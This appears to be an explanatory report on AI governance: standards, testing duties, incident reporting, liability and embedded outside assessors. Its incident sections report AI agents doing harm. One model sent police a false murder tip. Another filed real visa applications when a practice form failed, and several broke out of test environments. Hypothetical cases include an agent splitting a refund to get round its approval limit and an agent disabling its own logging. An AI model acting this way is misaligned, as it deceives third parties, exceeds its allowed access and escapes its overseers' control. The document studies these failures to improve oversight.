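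ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation decides what to monitor, keeps records, audits itself and corrects failures. The organisation chooses the methods and limits. If a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds, a certificate shows that the shop has a procedure for monitoring the agent, but not that the agent makes few mistakes.

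The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a standard specifically for AI agents, in 2025. It requires tests at least every three months, including attacks by outside testers, as well as checks for invented facts and unsafe use of tools. The refund agent falls outside most of the laws above, so this standard comes closest to what the shop needs. The underwriting company also sells insurance for AI agents, which gives it a financial interest in tests that find real weaknesses.

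### Which rules require worst-case testing

Only a few of these texts explicitly require a search for the worst failures. Article 55 requires it for the most capable models, and AIUC-1 requires it for agents whose owners want a certificate. SB 53 and the RAISE Act focus on catastrophic risk but let the developer choose the tests. Article 9 requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse, and Article 15 requires resistance to attacks. Neither article mentions adversarial testing, but a provider would probably need some to show that it complies with either.

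The OMB memo, Article 72 and ISO/IEC 42001 mainly concern ordinary performance and monitoring. An organisation could satisfy them with good average results and still miss a rare, severe failure. The 2011 bank guidance went further by calling for tests with extreme inputs, but these were meant to find where a model breaks down rather than to guard against attackers.

Few of the texts specify a method. Article 55 explicitly requires adversarial testing, but it doesn't set a duration, a number of attempts, a level of skill for the testers or a maximum success rate for attacks. The Act does require providers to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which gives the Commission grounds to object to a token effort. The FDA's change plans come closest to setting numerical limits, which the manufacturer proposes and the FDA authorises in advance.

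### Flexible or precise duties

The main argument for flexible duties is that good methods are still being developed. If a law specified today's tests, they could soon become useless, like OpenAI's older tests for extremist content, which every model passed. The right limit also depends on the harm, so a single limit couldn't suit both an AI that handles refunds and one that prescribes medicine. And once a law sets a limit for a test, developers have a reason to train their systems to pass that test.

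Precise duties are easier to enforce than flexible ones. An authority can much more easily prove that an incident report was three days late than that a monitoring system was not "proportionate". Flexible duties also let a company choose a limit that its system already meets, or a favourable way of counting. In the sepsis study, the same model looked better under one method of counting than another. Article 15 would require a provider to declare its system's accuracy, but doesn't specify which method to use.

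The EU's delay also weakens the case for flexible rules. The AI Act's general duties were supposed to let companies decide how to comply, but lawmakers postponed them partly because the detailed standards were late. Companies evidently wanted the term "appropriate" clarified before the duties took effect.

It would make sense for a law to require every provider to publish its sample size, counting method, margin of error and results for separate groups, while allowing different failure rates for different uses. For the most dangerous uses, a regulator could approve the limits in advance, as the FDA does. Advance approval takes expert staff and slows companies down, so it would be hard to extend to every AI agent that handles refunds.

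### The rules compared

| Rule | Who it binds | Worst-case testing | Reporting deadline | Maximum penalty | In force on 6 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9, 12, 15 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Implied | Deployers report serious incidents immediately | €15m or 3% of turnover | No; from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | No | 2, 10 or 15 days | National rules, or €15m or 3% from the AI Office | Formally yes, but probably little effect yet |
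| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable models | Yes | Without undue delay | €15m or 3% of turnover | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Providers that sign it | Yes | 2 to 15 days | None of its own | Yes, voluntary |
| OMB M-25-21 | US federal agencies | No | None fixed | None, but the agency must stop using the system | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Developer chooses the tests | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1m per violation | Yes |
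| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Developer chooses the tests | 72 hours | $1m, then $3m | No; from 1 January 2027 |
| US bank guidance of 2026 | Banks, as non-binding guidance | Bank chooses the tests | None | None of its own | Yes |
| FDA device rules | Manufacturers; hospitals for some reports | Depends on the device and plan | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent | Recall, seizure and civil penalties | Yes |
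| NIST framework | Nobody | Recommended | None | None | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that seek a certificate | No | None fixed | Loss of certificate | Voluntary |
| AIUC-1 | Companies that seek a certificate for an agent | Yes, at least every three months | None set by law | Loss of certificate | Voluntary |

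## Who answers when monitoring fails or finds harm

A law can give a provider 15 days to report a serious incident, but the provider can't report one it hasn't heard about. Several companies often run an AI system together, and each sees only part of it. Who has to act when something goes wrong depends partly on their contracts and partly on what each company knew.

### Developer, vendor and shop

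Suppose the shop bought its refund agent from a software vendor, which built it on a language model rented from a developer. The three companies divide the work roughly like this:

| Company | What it can see | What it can change | What it should tell the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests and replies from many customers, if its terms allow it to look | The model, its safety filters and the routing of requests | Planned changes, retirement dates and known faults |
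| Vendor | Conversations and tool calls at every shop that uses the agent | The agent's instructions, document search and tools | New versions, and faults found at other shops |
| Shop | Orders, returned parcels, payments and complaints | The returns policy, the refund limit and whether the agent runs at all | Wrong refunds and refusals, and changes of policy |

The developer can't recognise a wrong refusal because it doesn't have the shop's returns policy. The shop can, but it may not know that the model changed the night before.

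Passing on small errors matters because the combined reports can reveal a problem that a single shop might miss. Suppose 200 shops use the agent, each finds an average of one wrong refusal a week, and an update doubles the rate. A shop that now finds two has little reason to worry, since it would find two or more in about a quarter of ordinary weeks. The vendor would count about 400 instead of 200, too large an increase to be chance, but only if the shops send in their errors. Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of information about data, model components and incidents among the obstacles that affect every kind of monitoring.

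The shop's contract with the vendor should therefore cover at least these points:

- The vendor records which model version wrote each reply, and announces changes before they take effect.
- The shop receives the full trace of each conversation in a form it can store.
- Each side tells the other about a suspected fault within a fixed number of hours.
- The shop may test a copy of the agent, including with attacks.
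- Both sides preserve the faulty version and its logs until they agree on the cause.
- The contract states who pays for repairs and for customers' losses.

A small shop has little power to negotiate with a large model developer, but it can choose between vendors and ask each one which of these terms it has obtained from the developer.

These terms settle which of the companies pays, but a customer can usually still hold the shop responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

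Beyond contracts, the division of responsibility is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. The problem is harder with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), Matias and Zhang point out that developers of these models can't easily observe incidents, so they call for reports from the whole chain of companies that deploy them.

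A company can start repairs before anyone has decided who is to blame. In 2026 Anthropic's models broke into real systems during security tests because an outside partner mistakenly left the test machines connected to the internet. According to the security news site CyberScoop, Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" and promised stricter checks on its vendors. That approach is a good rule for the shop too, because its customers can't repair the vendor's document search.

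### Owner, risk staff and auditors

One named person in the shop, probably the customer-service manager, should own the agent. The owner decides which errors are acceptable, sets the alert thresholds and can switch the agent off. Risk staff who don't work for the owner review those decisions and can object to a release. Auditors periodically check both the owner and the risk staff and report to the board.

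Banks have long separated these roles. In its 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve called the risk staff's task "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed people with enough independence and influence to get a model changed.

The separation is useful because owners benefit when alerts fall. Suppose the manager raises the alert threshold and daily alerts drop from 180 to 60. Raising it may be the right decision if the shop has only one reviewer, but the chart would look the same if the agent had improved. To tell the difference, risk staff need a record of who changed the threshold, when and why. They also need to read some of the conversations that no longer trigger an alert.

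An auditor can check a random sample of closed alerts. Each alert should have led to a diagnosis, a change in the system, a regression test and, where customers lost money, a payment. If one in ten alerts was closed without a real repair, a sample of 20 would include none of those alerts about 12% of the time, and a sample of 30 about 4%. A shop too small to have its own risk staff could give the job to someone in finance, provided that person doesn't report to the customer-service manager.

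Logs and job titles don't help if the first person to see a warning doesn't pass it on. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Its later technical report acknowledged that an internal team had noticed unauthorised communication by the models in late May, but nobody had escalated it. US congressman Greg Casar drew attention to this in a September letter to Anthropic's chief executive, asking whether Anthropic had collected network logs from its own test environments and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them" (Casar, 2026). Any organisation that runs agents should be able to name the person responsible for reviewing its logs.

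### How many hospitals check their models

Hospitals provide some of the best survey evidence on deployers. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 national survey. About 65% used predictive models, mostly supplied by the company that made their health-records software. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

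Nearly four in ten of these hospitals therefore relied on someone else's evidence of accuracy. That is risky because the same sepsis model can perform quite differently at two hospitals. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to evaluate their models locally, so patients at poorer hospitals probably had less protection.

The survey relied on hospitals' own reports. A hospital could have checked its model once and never again, so these figures may overstate how many had continuous monitoring. They also date from 2023, and practice may have improved since.

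### The three clocks of an incident

A false tip to the Philadelphia police shows how long an incident can go unnoticed. Anthropic had given Claude Haiku 4.5 the automated task of inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, and submitted the form.

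Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, uses the case to distinguish at least three clocks: when an incident happens, when the company detects it and when the company tells those affected. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the dates:

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| The model submits the tip | 18 July | 0 |
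| Anthropic finds it | 28 September | 72 |
| Anthropic tells the police | 7 October | 81 |
| Anthropic publishes its report | 9 October | 83 |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Almost 90% of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Anthropic then took nine days to disclose the incident, which would have met a 15-day reporting deadline like the EU's, because such deadlines usually start when a company becomes aware of an incident. A company with poor monitoring can therefore meet these deadlines and still inform people months after the incident.

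The tip did little harm because a spam filter stopped it, not because of anything Anthropic did. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. If the filter had let it through, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but according to ABC News they "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic's October report describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it can't complete a task. The tip doesn't fit that description well, since the model faced no obstacle. Another case in the report fits better. According to Hoefer, a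 model was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form, and when that failed to load, it found the real one on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed.

Other incidents at Anthropic took even longer to detect. Casar notes that the earliest of the three break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July had happened in April. The company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and Casar sees no sign that Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January. The company's first search missed it, and staff found the relevant transcripts only in August, while collecting material for METR's review of the incidents.

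Random sampling would not have solved this problem, because a 5% sample has a 95% chance of missing a single false tip. Sampling is better suited to frequent faults. If the shop's agent wrongly refuses 40 customers a day, staff who read 5% of conversations should see the fault within a day. For rare actions with outside effects, it is better to record and check every one. A log of all the forms an agent submitted on outside websites would probably have been short enough for someone to read.

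By the end of August, Anthropic had a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test or use internet access it isn't supposed to have. The classifier might not have stopped Claude's false homicide tip to Philadelphia police, because the task required visits to live web pages. After finding the tip, Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

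Disclosure may also have to happen in stages. Anthropic informed the agencies involved and briefed the White House, but left organisations' names out of its public report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Staged disclosure is sensible as long as the public report isn't delayed until every weakness is fixed.

### The October 2026 practices

A week after Anthropic's report, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents with AI agents in training and testing. The agencies call AI "super intelligence" (SI), now the federal government's preferred term. The practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

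Under NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a control incident happens when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and this undermines the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether written down or only implied. The incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

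For the refund agent, the definitions would work like this:

| Event | Classification |
|---|---|
| The agent can't refund more than £100 without approval, so it splits a £400 refund into four | Control incident, even if the shop owed the customer £400 |
| It tries the same trick, but the payment tool blocks it | Near miss |
| A thief's hidden instructions make it pay a stranger | Not primarily a control incident, because an attacker directed the agent |
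| It refuses a valid return because it read an old policy | An ordinary error |

The false tip is a harder case. Anthropic's instructions didn't forbid forms, but most people would consider "don't lie to the police" an implicit rule. The NSA (2026) announcement is somewhat confusing because it describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts". A company that followed it might not record a case where a model switched off its own logging but harmed no one. The definition in the practices is better, because switching off logging removes the evidence of whatever the model does next.

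Companies should give agents only the access they need, restrict them to approved network addresses and build a way to stop them quickly. They should assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigured systems. They should also decide in advance how to score an incident's severity, hold drills and give outsiders a way to report problems.

According to Hoefer, the agencies want preserved evidence, a reconstruction of what the agent did, tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and a written review after an incident. Companies should also strengthen their controls before the agent resumes work.

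One common way to make a log tamper-resistant is to include in every entry a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 50, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. A person who can rewrite every later entry could still hide the change, so the company regularly copies the latest fingerprint to a separate system. Tamper resistance is particularly useful with agents, because an agent that can edit files may be able to edit its own log.

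In a root-cause analysis, investigators keep asking why until they reach something they can change. The model sent a false tip because its task was to try things on random web pages and its instructions didn't mention forms. Investigators might then ask why it could reach live forms, and why nobody noticed for 72 days. If they stopped at the first answer, they would add "don't submit forms" to the instructions and leave the monitoring as it was.

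The agencies also want senior executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to decide only after learning the risks, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). They warn against relying only on AI to monitor AI, but Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that companies rely on it almost entirely because there is too much data for people to read. For example, when Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts, the first stage flagged 9.2 million, which would take about 90 people a full year to read at one minute each. People can still read the most serious cases and a random sample of what the AI monitor dismissed.

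These practices are voluntary and aimed mainly at organisations that train or test very capable agents, but the government may demand more. Hoefer reports that a White House task force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and that one of its members is designing a process for doing so.

### When a company knows about a possible danger

On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its monitoring detected messages about violence. Its staff had considered alerting the Canadian police, but the company decided against it because it judged that the messages did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the police after the shooting.

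The monitoring worked in this case, since it found the account and people reviewed it. But a ban protects the company's service more than it protects the public, because the user can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did, or carry on without a chatbot.

Later in February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria for contacting police more flexible and would set up a direct contact with them. It acknowledged that it would have reported the account under the new rules, though that doesn't prove the police could have prevented the shooting.

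A duty to report every banned user would also do harm. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts a year for messages about violence, and five of the users would go on to attack someone. If it reported them all, police would receive 2,000 reports for each future attacker. Most would concern novelists, angry teenagers and people in distress, some of whom might stop asking for help. If trained reviewers could narrow the list to 200 accounts that included three of the five attackers, about one report in 67 would concern a future attacker. Police could realistically look into 200 reports, but the reviewers would miss the other two attackers.

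The requirement that a threat be "imminent" was the weakest part of OpenAI's old rule. Eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, and a person can plan an attack for a long time. Evidence of a specific target, a plan or access to weapons seems a better basis for a report than how soon an attack is expected.

Courts have faced a similar question with therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. An AI provider doesn't have a therapist's training or relationship with the user, so the comparison has limits. But a provider that reads dangerous messages and decides how to respond should at least write down its criteria, have a qualified person make the decision and record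 the reasons. It should also check whether banned users return.

### Why companies may prefer not to report

If knowing about a danger creates a duty, a company has a reason to find out less or write less down. Hoefer explains that a candid incident report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. The same details that could help engineers elsewhere prevent the next incident could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove fault.

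Suppose a report would add $200,000 to a company's expected legal costs. If the company stays silent, there is a 5% chance that someone finds out and the company pays a $1 million penalty, the maximum for one violation under California's SB 53. The expected cost of silence is then only $50,000. Lawmakers could make reporting the cheaper choice by raising the penalty above $4 million, making discovery more likely, or reducing the cost of honest reports.

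Matias and Zhang think New York's RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They propose infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, together with strong standards for documenting and reducing conflicts of interest. They also warn that reports will be unreliable until there are standards for their content. According to Hoefer, the AI governance research organisation GovAI recommends extending reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports.

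American aviation offers a working model. Pilots and other staff can report near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate them and removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. US courts also limit the use of later repairs as evidence of negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make them.

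Too much protection would leave injured people unable to prove their case. The best compromise is probably to protect near-miss reports and a company's own analysis of what went wrong, but not the underlying logs, which outsiders often need to check the company's account. Anthropic told Casar that its production safeguards would have prevented the break-ins. He replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while it withheld the logs.

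### Liability for defects that appear after sale

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it first sold the product. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from something still under the manufacturer's control, such as a software update or the lack of one needed for safety. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

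Suppose a company sells a hospital a sepsis model in January 2027 and updates it in June. The update causes the model to miss cases it would have caught before, and a patient suffers lasting harm. The company can't defend itself by proving that the January version worked. If the company had sent no update, but its monitoring showed that the model had become unsafe, it could be liable for failing to correct the model.

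The hospital could become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the model outside the company's control. Retraining it on data from local patients might count, so the hospital should settle this with the company first.

The directive also weakens the incentive to keep poor records. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. Choosing not to look for faults is no safe strategy either. A manufacturer may escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered, but the test is the general state of scientific knowledge, including during the time it controlled the product. What the company itself happened to know doesn't matter. (Member states may restrict this defence.)

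The rules cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. The customer who couldn't return her kettle would therefore have to rely on consumer or contract law, as would an applicant refused a loan because of a faulty credit model.

### Assessors inside the companies

Courts usually act after someone has suffered harm. Outside assessors might find a weakness earlier, if a company lets them see enough. Two AI developers announced such arrangements in autumn 2026, Anthropic in *An update on independent evaluators* and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

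| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | The assessors publish independently |
| What the company can hold back | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

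METR has broad access at Anthropic, so it is more likely to find a problem that nobody thought to include in an agreement. OpenAI's arrangement uses four organisations with different skills, which could reveal more kinds of failure. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is accurate about access but overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order changes. METR can only publish what it finds, and it depends on the company's continued cooperation. A company could make its redactions easier to trust by marking each one and giving the reason.

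Critics quoted by CyberScoop think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known research organisations, including METR, and ask why they don't use established cybersecurity firms. Those firms know more about break-ins and preserving evidence, but probably less about why a model broke in, so a serious investigation may need both. METR now works inside both companies, which helps it compare them, but a gap in its methods could leave the same failure undetected at both.
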